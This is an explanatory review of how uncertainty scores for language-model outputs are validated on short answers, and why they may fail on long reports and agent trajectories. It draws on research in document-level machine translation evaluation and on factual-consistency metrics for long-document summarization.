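# Why uncertainty methods validated on short answers may fail on long reports and agent trajectories

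## How uncertainty scores work and how they are tested on short answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluently whether or not the content is true. When a model presents something false or unsupported by its sources as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Uncertainty quantification tries to flag such errors by giving each output an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the output is wrong. A confidence score is the same measure reversed, so it should be low when the output is wrong. With a good score, a system can withhold doubtful answers, pass them to a person or look up the information.

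Most of the evidence that these scores work comes from questions with short answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such a question with one that needs a long answer. The answer to "Who is the author of the novel 1984?" is a name, so there is only one claim to judge. "Who is George Orwell?" calls for a biography, with dozens of claims about schooling, wars and books, some of which may be true and others false. Agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools and reacting to the results. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that asks the customer for an ID, queries a database, and must then decide whether to finalize the reservation or ask more about dates and budget. Judging this agent means judging a sequence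 of actions, some of which are hard to undo.

### Four families of score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token-probability scores start from these numbers. The probability of a whole output s, given the input x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or in logarithms a sum:

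log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

Nearly every factor is below one, so the product shrinks as the output grows, whatever its truth. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked on machine translation and speech recognition, where outputs differ in length, and they divided by the number of tokens N:

length-normalized score = (1/N) Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

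This correction can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and every token in a twenty-token sentence has a probability of 0.9. The short answer has the higher raw probability, 0.72 compared with 0.12, but the long sentence has the higher geometric mean per token, 0.90 compared with 0.85. The calculation alone doesn't show which ranking is right. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) interprets normalization as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, and notes that it has worked in practice but has little theoretical support. In the paper's tests, normalization made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage with answers of varying length, and none on TriviaQA, where the answers are single words or very short phrases.

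Wording causes a separate problem. A model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain about anything that matters, yet its token probabilities are spread over both. Consistency scores deal with this by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how far they agree. The simplest count the different answers; others build a table of pairwise similarities and summarize it. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, sorts the samples into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model trained to recognize entailment makes that decision. The probability of a group c is the sum over the answers in it, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

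P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the groups c

Some providers hide token probabilities. For these cases, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024) replace P(c | x) with the share of sampled answers that fall in the group, and report similar performance.

Suppose a model answers "Who wrote 1984?" five times, with "George Orwell", "Orwell", "It was George Orwell", "Orwell wrote it" and "Aldous Huxley". The first four form one group and the last forms another, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The counting version of semantic entropy, in natural logarithms, is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. An entropy over the exact strings would treat all five answers as different and give ln 5, or about 1.61, the highest value possible with five samples, even though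 four of them name the same author. If all five answers had named Orwell, semantic entropy would be zero.

Comparing samples can reveal errors that vary between runs, but not errors that the model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and then answer KRAS G12D on the next. If the model has instead picked up a misconception from its training data, it repeats the same error in sample after sample, and the entropy stays near zero.

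One can also ask the model itself whether its answer is correct. The simplest method, stated confidence, is to prompt it for a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a less direct method called P(True). The model proposes an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the score is the probability the model gives to the reply "True". P(True) worked better in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 52 billion parameters. It worked better still when the second prompt also listed other answers the model had sampled. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared nearly thirty methods and found P(True) mostly no better than random on models of 7 and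 12 billion parameters. They suspect that the models were too small. Today's models are far more capable than any of these, so self-evaluation may well rank differently against other methods now.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and learns from labelled examples which patterns go with correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a forerunner, an extra output that estimates the probability "I know" from the question alone. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the model's final hidden state. The "I know" estimates were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, and the regression likewise lost accuracy when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

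The families overlap. Bakman and colleagues classify semantic entropy as a probability-based method because its main version uses token probabilities, while Vashurin and colleagues classify it as a sampling method. In practice, the choice of method depends as much on access to the model as on theory. Probes need a model whose internals are open, and Oh and colleagues point out that most of the frontier models people use as agents do not consistently provide token probabilities.

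### The standard test

A typical validation starts with a set of questions with known answers. TriviaQA is a frequent choice, and its reference answers average 4.3 tokens in the version that Vashurin and colleagues use. The model answers each question once, and the method under test computes an uncertainty score without access to the reference answer. A checking procedure then compares the model's answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues count an answer as right if its Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap based on the longest common subsequence, exceeds 0.3. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues use GPT-4 to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. The last step is to choose a statistic that compares the scores with the labels.

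AUROC, the most common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Kuhn and colleagues measured 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with a 30-billion-parameter model. Counting the different meanings among ten samples reached 0.79, because the model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.9 to questions it got right. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for both their probe and entropy without grouping by meaning. Semantic entropy's lead is useful, but it still ranks the wrong answer above the right one in about a fifth of such pairs.

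PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, measures what a user would gain by throwing out the least confident answers. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), on programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the procedure in its current form. Sort the outputs by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain fraction, take the average quality of the rest, and repeat for every fraction from none to all. The area under the resulting curve then goes on a scale between random rejection and an oracle that always rejects the worst output first:

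PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

Suppose seven of ten answers are right and the user rejects three. The oracle removes the three wrong ones and leaves 100% accuracy, while random rejection leaves 70% on average. A score that catches two of the three errors leaves six right answers out of seven, or 86%, which is a little over half of the possible gain over random rejection. PRR pools this comparison over all rejection rates. A PRR of 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Malinin and Gales call a score with a PRR below 0 "perverse", because it is higher for good outputs than for bad ones. PRR also works with graded quality, so it needs no cut-off such as a Rouge-L of 0.3. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have chosen those cut-offs rather arbitrarily, which makes AUROC figures from different papers hard to compare.

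Both statistics depend only on how the scores rank the answers. Calibration is about whether the scores match actual accuracy, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size. ECE suits stated confidence and P(True) because they are already probabilities. A semantic entropy of 0.50 is not a probability, so testing its calibration first requires a conversion fitted on labelled data.

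A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and the reverse is also possible. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a score gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5 and its PRR is 0, because it gives no reason to reject one answer before another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any constant forecast that matches the overall success rate. A score that instead gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC and a PRR of 1, but its average confidence exceeds the true accuracy by about 29 percentage points. A user deciding which answers to check needs good ranking, and one deciding how much to risk on an answer needs good calibration as well.

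### What short answers take for granted

Five features of short-answer questions make this procedure possible, and neither long texts nor trajectories share them fully. (A trajectory is the complete record of an agent's work on a task, with its actions and the results they brought back.)

In a short-answer test, the model has all its input before it begins to answer. Oh and colleagues describe the usual subject of these tests as a static system that acquires no new information after the first prompt. In a long text, the model's earlier sentences become input for later ones, so a false claim near the top can lead to more false claims later. In an agent trajectory, tools and users supply new input at every turn, and the agent can reduce its uncertainty by asking a question, which a trivia test does not allow.

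A short answer is also a single output, short enough for a single score. If a whole biography gets one score, readers can't tell from it which claims are wrong. Splitting the text into claims helps, but that step can also go wrong. A trajectory mixes text from the model with text from databases and customers, and errors in each have quite different sources. Computing a consistency score from ten samples of a trajectory means running the whole task ten times.

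A trivia answer gets one label, right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, checked the 150 claims in them by hand, and found 45 false. A single label for a whole biography would reveal little about this mix of true and false claims. An agent's attempt to book a flight can be labeled by its overall outcome, but its individual steps are harder to label because whether a step achieved its aim may depend on what happens afterwards.

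Trivia questions are also nearly independent of one another as test items. A mistake about one novelist is almost no evidence of how the model will do on the next question. Claims in a biography are more often right or wrong together. If the model has confused two people with the same name, a dozen claims may be wrong for that one reason, so 150 claims about 21 people amount to fewer than 150 separate tests. Steps in a trajectory depend on each other too. Lin and colleagues measured linked errors in real agent runs, and because of such links, the chance that the task succeeds can't be calculated by simply multiplying the confidence in each step.

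Finally, it is easy to tell whether two short answers mean the same thing. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, their entailment check matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Mistakes still occur, however. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct launch date as a likely confabulation. Longer passages can agree in part, and a sentence resampled from a biography may discuss the subject's family where the original discussed their profession. That difference reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, not about any fact. For actions, the test would have to compare consequences, because two differently worded database queries may do the same thing, while two almost identical booking commands may book the customer for different days.

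### Quality metrics and uncertainty scores

Researchers in translation and summarization encountered the difficulties of long text earlier, in their work with quality metrics. These are formulas or trained models that rate the quality of a text, usually by comparing it with a reference text or the source document. An uncertainty score has to predict errors without a reference, using only the model's probabilities, samples, statements or activations.

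Evaluation metrics and uncertainty scores both reduce a text to a number, and both have been shown to work on short items, where that reduction does little harm. In both, averaging over sentences can hide one serious error among many good sentences. But they can fail for different reasons. A metric may fail because the document is too long for it to process at once, or because the reference is only one of many acceptable texts, and neither problem affects a score computed from token probabilities. A consistency score will miss a false claim that the model repeats in every sample, whereas a metric with a correct reference can still catch it. A metric's failure on long text is therefore a reason to test the corresponding uncertainty score there, but is not itself evidence that the score fails.

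Researchers often use a quality metric to label the answers on which they test an uncertainty score, so a flawed metric distorts the test even if the score is sound. Vashurin and colleagues note that word-overlap metrics such as Rouge-L rate an answer highly even if it differs from the reference only by a "not". Their results on short news summaries contain a likely example of this distortion. Conditional PMI, an uncertainty score based on token probabilities, did far better than every other method when they measured quality with Rouge-L, but not when they used AlignScore, which compares texts with a language model. They suspect that Rouge-L is at fault.

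## Machine translation: from scoring sentences to scoring documents

Until recently, researchers mostly had raters judge machine translations one sentence at a time, in random order and without the surrounding text. They did this because whole documents cost more to judge and because the translation programs worked sentence by sentence. As the programs improved, this practice began to hide the remaining differences between their translations and those of human translators.

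### What raters miss in single sentences

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues reported that their Chinese-to-English system had reached parity with professional translators on news articles. Bilingual crowd workers had rated single sentences, and their average ratings for the human and machine versions did not differ significantly. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that the lack of context explained this result. They asked professional translators which version of the same translations was better, allowing ties. Four raters saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, or how well each version conveyed its meaning. Four others saw only the English and judged fluency. Both tests used 50 whole articles, averaging about eight sentences each, and 104 single sentences.

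| Judgment | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Article | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Article | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Adequacy raters preferred the machine translation of single sentences, though not significantly, and the human translation of whole articles. The sentence figures come from only two of the four raters, because the other two had already seen some of the sentences in the articles they rated. The two raters behind the sentence figures also preferred the human version of whole articles, by 49% to 36%, so a change of raters does not explain the shift.

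The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Raters often disagreed, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only between 0.13 and 0.32. The significance test for adequacy also treats 178 untied judgments as independent, although they cover only 50 articles. When each article is decided by majority vote, the human translation wins 25 and the machine translation 16, a difference that is not significant by the same test.

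In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator consistently called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences may object to "Twitter" but cannot know that the name keeps changing. Läubli and colleagues also noticed that the human translations linked sentences with more suitable connectives, and they expected context to reveal mistranslations of ambiguous words.

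It is unclear how large this effect would be today. The 2018 system translated each sentence without seeing the others, so it could keep a name consistent only by luck. A language model can now translate a whole article at once. Kim (2025), in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, finds that context is pervasive but not all of it directly influences human judgment. Kim also suspects that earlier estimates of how many sentences need context are artifacts of the methods used.

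Any method that cuts a report into claims and scores each one alone can still miss inconsistencies between them, such as the app's three different names. Each name might score well, and no rule for combining the scores would reveal the inconsistency.

### Language models mark fewer errors in longer texts

Language models can now do part of the raters' work. A common format is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an annotator marks every stretch of text that contains an error and records its type and severity. The score is the sum of the penalties, typically 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. An annotator who reads a whole document should therefore reach the same total as one who reads it in pieces, apart from errors that only context reveals.

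In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) tested whether language models come close to this. They used English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese translations with human MQM annotations from the 2024 edition of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. The models read the text in segments of one or a few sentences (averaging 103 tokens, source and translation combined), as whole documents (507 tokens), or in random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). Domhan and Zhu joined the human annotations in the same way, so the total human error count was the same at all three lengths.

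Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, three commercial models from 2024, all marked fewer errors per document as the input grew. Domhan and Zhu then added up the penalties for each translation system and measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that came out in the same order as in the human annotations. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. Ranking accuracy fell with length for Haiku and GPT-4o but not for Sonnet. A model can miss many errors and still rank the systems correctly if it misses about the same share of each system's errors.

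A later version of the study adds three models with downloadable weights. Its table of running times also lets us estimate how many errors went unmarked. Multiplying the running time by the errors marked per second, then dividing by the 13,423 translated documents, gives the average number of errors marked per document. The table below shows these estimates for two of the models, along with the ranking accuracy reported by Domhan and Zhu. The sentence-by-sentence rows show the results of a fix they propose.

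| Model | Method | Accuracy, one document | Accuracy, five documents | Errors per document, one at a time | Errors per document, five at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Whole text at once | 82.0% | 72.6% | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sentence by sentence | 85.0% | 86.6% | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole text at once | 72.1% | 72.6% | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sentence by sentence | 80.6% | 82.3% | 8.9 | 8.6 |

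When DeepSeek-V3 read five documents at once, it marked half as many errors per document and its accuracy fell by more than nine points. Qwen2.5-32B marked nearly two thirds fewer errors, but its accuracy, which was much lower to begin with, did not fall.

Domhan and Zhu propose that language models stop listing errors early because a complete list is longer than the answers they usually write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens on average when asked for all the errors in an English–German document. When it took the same documents segment by segment, its answers added up to about 1,000 tokens. In Chatbot Arena, a large collection of conversations with chatbots, 99% of replies are shorter than 516 tokens. This comparison alone cannot rule out other causes, such as difficulty reading a long input.

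### Asking about one sentence at a time

Two simple remedies failed. Domhan and Zhu replaced the short worked examples in the prompt with five examples about as long as the text under test, but this barely raised the number of errors found and did not stop the fall in accuracy. They also asked the model for an overall quality score in addition to its list of errors, but length also degraded that score. Asking a model once how confident it is in a whole report could have the same problem.

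Focus Sentence Prompting worked by narrowing the question. The model receives the full source and the full translation, but the prompt asks only for the errors in one sentence. A program repeats this for every sentence and collects the marked errors. With five documents in the input, Qwen2.5-14B ranked translation systems 12 points more accurately with this method than with the ordinary prompt. Extra context even seems to have helped. DeepSeek-V3 reached 81.4% accuracy when given only the segment being scored, 85.0% with the whole document and 86.6% with five documents.

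The model still reads the long text here, and only its answer is short. If long input were the main problem, the error counts should have fallen here too, but they hardly moved.

The method takes longer because the model has to answer once per sentence. DeepSeek-V3 needed 156 minutes instead of 46 for the groups of five documents. More fundamentally, the method cannot penalize a sentence that the translator left out, because it only asks about sentences in the translation. Claim-by-claim scoring of a report also misses omitted content. Having the whole document in view makes it possible for the models to catch inconsistent names or broken references between sentences, but Domhan and Zhu did not test whether they do. Their experiments measure only whether performance holds up as the text grows.

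The other successful fix was training on texts of mixed lengths. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples from the 2023 competition, mostly segments but also 6,530 documents and 1,305 groups of five. Error counts became more stable across lengths, and ranking accuracy stayed high even for language pairs absent from the training data. Because the model reads the whole translation in one pass, it can in principle mark an omitted sentence, so Domhan and Zhu recommend it over Focus Sentence Prompting. It marked fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods but ranked systems no worse, so a longer list of errors is not necessarily better. Its drawback is that it requires human annotations of long texts.

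### Error-free text scores worse as it grows

Quality estimation scores a translation against its source, without a human reference. It is therefore the closest thing translation research has to an uncertainty score, although the score usually comes from a separate model rather than the one that wrote the translation.

Long translations may really be worse, so a low score on one does not by itself show bias. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore built texts that differ in length but not in quality. They started with professional translations from English into ten languages, which other professionals had revised and often completely rewritten. From the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, they formed five passages: the first segment, the first two, and so on up to all five. No passage exceeded 500 tokens. They regard the revised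 translations as free of errors, so they count any fall in the score from the shortest passage to the longest as an effect of length.

All six methods tested gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments, in every language. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 QE and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, two models trained to predict human ratings. For four language models that mark errors using the MQM scheme, the drop was 1.7 to 13.5 points. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale and a major one by 20, so the drop for MetricX was equivalent to one or two additional minor errors. MetricX scored the longer passage lower in 80% of the 472 documents.

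Part of the decline may be justified. If the revisers missed occasional small flaws, five segments would contain more of them than one, and MQM adds flaws up. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that the largest drops far exceed what such flaws would explain. A drop of 13.5 points would indeed require more than three extra minor errors in a few sentences of carefully revised text. The argument is less convincing for drops of 1.5 or 2 points, which amount to half a minor error or less.

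Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX's length bias to its training data. Longer texts in the human annotations are less often free of errors, so the model had few long, clean examples and learned to associate length with error. Larger versions of MetricX showed no less length bias in a related test. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its predictions by the length. This weakened the bias in passages of more than three segments, and agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the ordinary version.

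The fix resembles dividing a log probability by the number of tokens, but its final multiplication means that a serious mistranslation can carry as large a penalty in a long text as in a short one. A length-normalized log probability is still an average, so one bad sentence among fifty barely changes it. The same is true of averages over the sentences of a summary.

When translations differ in length but not in content, the direction of the length bias depends on the method. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired shorter and longer translations of the same source text and kept 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators both judged equal in quality. An unbiased method should favor the shorter version half of the time. MetricX favored it in 56% of pairs for translation out of English and 52% for translation into English, and CometKiwi in 50% and 60%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language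 model used to mark errors, favored it in only 41% and 42%. Two small language models stayed close to 50%.

The drop for longer passages is compatible with Domhan and Zhu's finding that language models mark too few errors in long text, because the two studies make different comparisons. Domhan and Zhu compare the marks on a whole text with the total for its parts, while Zhang and colleagues compare the marks on five segments with those on one. Suppose a model wrongly marks one error in each of five clean segments when it reads them separately, but only two in total when it reads them together. The longer passage gets a lower score than a single segment, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, even though the model has marked two errors instead of five. The same model could overlook real errors in a poor translation of the same length. The scores would then separate good long translations from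 bad ones less well, because the good ones would look worse than they are and the bad ones better.

The closest parallel among uncertainty scores is the raw probability of a whole output, which also falls as the output gets longer. When longer answers are also wrong more often, such a score can do well on a benchmark because it tracks length.

### Why sentence metrics can still rank systems on long text

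Despite these biases, sentence-level metrics still have some use for documents. Domhan and Zhu cite two works as evidence that metrics trained on sentences can evaluate longer spans. Vernikos and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to convert any pretrained metric into a document-level one, and Raunak, Kocmi and Post (2023) applied quality estimation to a window that slides along the document. The obstacle Domhan and Zhu name for such metrics is the input limit of the underlying models, which is often 512 tokens.

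Zhang and colleagues' own results also support the metrics. They measured how accurately MetricX with ordinary training ranks translation systems, allowing for uncertainty in the human ranking. Its accuracy was 86.9% on sentences and only slightly lower, 85.9%, on blocks of up to 2,000 tokens.

A metric that penalizes length can still rank translation systems well, because all the systems translate the same source and produce outputs of similar length, so the penalty largely cancels out. The penalty remains when comparing translations of documents that differ in length. People usually use uncertainty scores to compare outputs for different documents and decide which ones to check, so a metric's success at ranking systems on long text is weak evidence that a similar score would identify unreliable reports.

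Two other approaches extend the older metrics to long texts. *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation* (Haq, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) joined annotated sentences from the same domain into longer texts, gave each text a weighted average of its sentence scores, and trained a metric on the result. The metric's scores correlated better with human judgments than those of models trained only on short segments. But the training target is still an average of sentence scores, so it doesn't reflect errors that arise between sentences. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) splits a long translation into sentences, aligns them with the source sentences, and applies existing metrics to the aligned text. Alignment should help reveal source sentences with no counterpart in the translation, which Focus Sentence Prompting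 cannot do, though Domhan and Zhu warn that wrong alignments add noise. Using this method, Wang and colleagues found that many open-weight models fail to translate documents as long as their advertised limits.

### Longer segments in the WMT competitions

The models in Domhan and Zhu's study are now old, and the WMT competitions have since moved to longer text. For 2025, the organizers chose source texts that were longer and harder to translate. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did best at ranking whole systems. On individual segments, three older metrics did best: YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare numerical representations of words, and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Lavie and colleagues call the segment result surprising and ask for further analysis.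 Length may have contributed, but the segments also became harder and the mix of languages changed. All three metrics need a reference translation, which an uncertainty score never has.

Locating errors was harder still. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that the best automatic systems in the 2025 competition reached an F1 of only 9% to 13%, against 47% for human annotators. F1 combines the share of marked characters that belong to errors with the share of erroneous characters that were marked. The paper's own tests, on mostly long segments, used newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, and a more lenient measure that counts any overlap between two marks. On data from 2023, F1 was 39% to 44% between models and humans, and 51% between humans.

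The models also had trouble locating errors. At least 80% of the positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues had to search the text for the quotations. Because the same word may occur many times in a long text, the model in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) quotes some surrounding text with each error.

Humans and models also did poorly at recognizing error-free translations. On the 2023 data, human annotators agreed on which segments were error-free with an F1 of 0.10, and no model exceeded 0.15. Almaghout and colleagues think length is a likely reason, because several paragraphs of nearly perfect translation almost always contain something that one annotator will mark and another will let pass. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of receiving no marks, a text of twenty sentences would have only a 36%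 chance.

WMT26 (2026) nevertheless introduced a task in which participants must label each translation of a long segment as error-free or not, so that users can publish the error-free ones without further checks. Tests on short answers depend on the same kind of yes-or-no label, but human annotators seldom agree on it for text this long.

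## Summarization: checking facts against long documents

A rater can read a translation side by side with its source because the two are about the same length. A summary may be a small fraction of its source's length, so the rater must first find the passages that bear on each sentence. Researchers call a summary faithful, or factually consistent, if the source supports everything in it. A statement that the source doesn't support counts as an error even if it is true.

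### Three kinds of automatic check

Entailment models estimate how likely it is that one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. When these models are used to check a summary, the source is the premise, the summary is the hypothesis, and the entailment probability is the score.

Question-answering checks instead compare answers from the summary with answers from the source. In *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary and records the answers the summary gives. It then answers the same questions from the source, and the score depends on how well the answers match. Questions written from the source can also reveal what the summary leaves out. But ten questions about a 40-sentence summary are likely to leave many of its facts unchecked.

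Likelihood scores rate a summary by the probability that a language model assigns to it given the source. The best known, BARTScore, uses the model BART. It closely resembles a token-probability score, except that a different model wrote the summary.

### From whole documents to pairs of sentences

Researchers trained entailment models mostly on pairs of single sentences, and early attempts to apply them to summaries failed. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier result of 52% accuracy, barely above guessing. They suspected that text length was the problem. In one example, a three-sentence summary ends with a claim that the source doesn't support, but a model given the whole document and the whole summary produced an entailment probability of 0.91.

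Laban and colleagues then paired every source sentence with every summary sentence and ran the model on each pair. For each summary sentence they kept the highest probability, because one supporting sentence is enough. The three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the last stood out clearly as unsupported. The summary's score was the average, 0.67.

On six collections of news summaries with human labels, this method raised the balanced accuracy of one entailment model from 56.4% to 70.3%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%. A model trained on an additional fact-verification dataset scored 72.1% with or without the method. Poor performance on whole documents was therefore partly due to training, and better training could remove it.

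Cutting up the text also causes a problem when a summary sentence combines facts from two places in the source, because neither passage alone supports the sentence. This problem is worse for long documents, where related facts may be many pages apart.

### Seven rewrites of the same summary

Comparing every pair of sentences is slow for long sources. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, therefore added a search step. For each summary sentence sⱼ, a program finds the K source sentences closest to it in meaning and extends each with w neighboring sentences on either side. A metric M scores sⱼ against each of the resulting snippets dⱼₖ. The procedure keeps the highest score and averages over the m sentences of the summary:

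score(sⱼ) = max M(sⱼ, dⱼₖ), taken over k = 1, …, K

score(summary) = (1/m) Σⱼ score(sⱼ)

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used this procedure to test six metrics developed for short summaries. The six were BARTScore, SummaC-ZS (the method described above), SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval. SummaC-Conv is a version of SummaC that learns how to combine all the entailment scores for a sentence. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim, and UniEval treats evaluation as question answering. MiniCheck received full documents because it can read 32,000 tokens at once.

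The summaries came from three datasets. SQuALITY covers science-fiction stories (12.5 sentences per summary on average), LexAbSumm covers judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (4.2 sentences), and ScholarQABench contains long answers based on several computer science papers (43.2 sentences). The sources average between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways intended to leave it as faithful as before, so a good metric should give about the same score each time. The legal summaries showed the largest shifts:

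| Version of the summary | BARTScore | MiniCheck | SummaC-Conv | SummaC-ZS | AlignScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
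| Shortened | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Negated | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Source sentence added | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, while MiniCheck and UniEval changed little under most rewrites. On the other two datasets, the average shifts were mostly small, though increases and decreases can cancel out in an average.

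For the negated summaries, GPT-4o had to introduce negations without changing the meaning, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". An automatic check found that 54% to 68% of the negated sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other type of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues take this as a sign that the negation worked as intended, and note that checking single sentences may misclassify negations. But a logically equivalent sentence shouldn't contradict the original, and one of their examples changes a statement that certain programs learn from observations into a statement that they don't. The sharp drops in MiniCheck and UniEval scores may therefore be correct, because the summaries had become false. If so, the metrics whose scores barely changed failed, including AlignScore, which rose slightly on the stories, from 0.18 to 0.20.

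The added sentence came from the source but was unrelated to the summary's topic. It raised most scores, as expected for scores that average over sentences. If a legal summary of 4.2 sentences has a SummaC-ZS score of 0.38, adding a sentence with a perfect score should raise it to about 0.50, and the measured value was 0.48. For the longer story summaries, the same calculation predicts a rise from 0.13 to 0.19, which matches the measurement. Padding a text with copied sentences can therefore improve such a score.

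Averaging may also explain why scores were most stable on ScholarQABench. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this stability to repetition across the source papers, which makes evidence easier to find. But if rewriting shifts each sentence's score independently, the average over 43 sentences moves only about a third as much as the average over four. Stability that comes from averaging is weak evidence that the metric scores each sentence correctly.

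### Claims that resemble much of the source

Mujahid and colleagues also measured each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in its source. A high value suggests a general claim that draws on many passages. In the legal and story summaries, such claims scored lower, with the sharpest declines on AlignScore and BARTScore. In ScholarQABench, they scored higher on many metrics, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

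The paper concludes that the metrics are least reliable for broad claims with scattered evidence. This is plausible, since the procedure compares a claim with one snippet at a time. But the experiment shows only that the scores change, which could also happen if broad claims are wrong more often.

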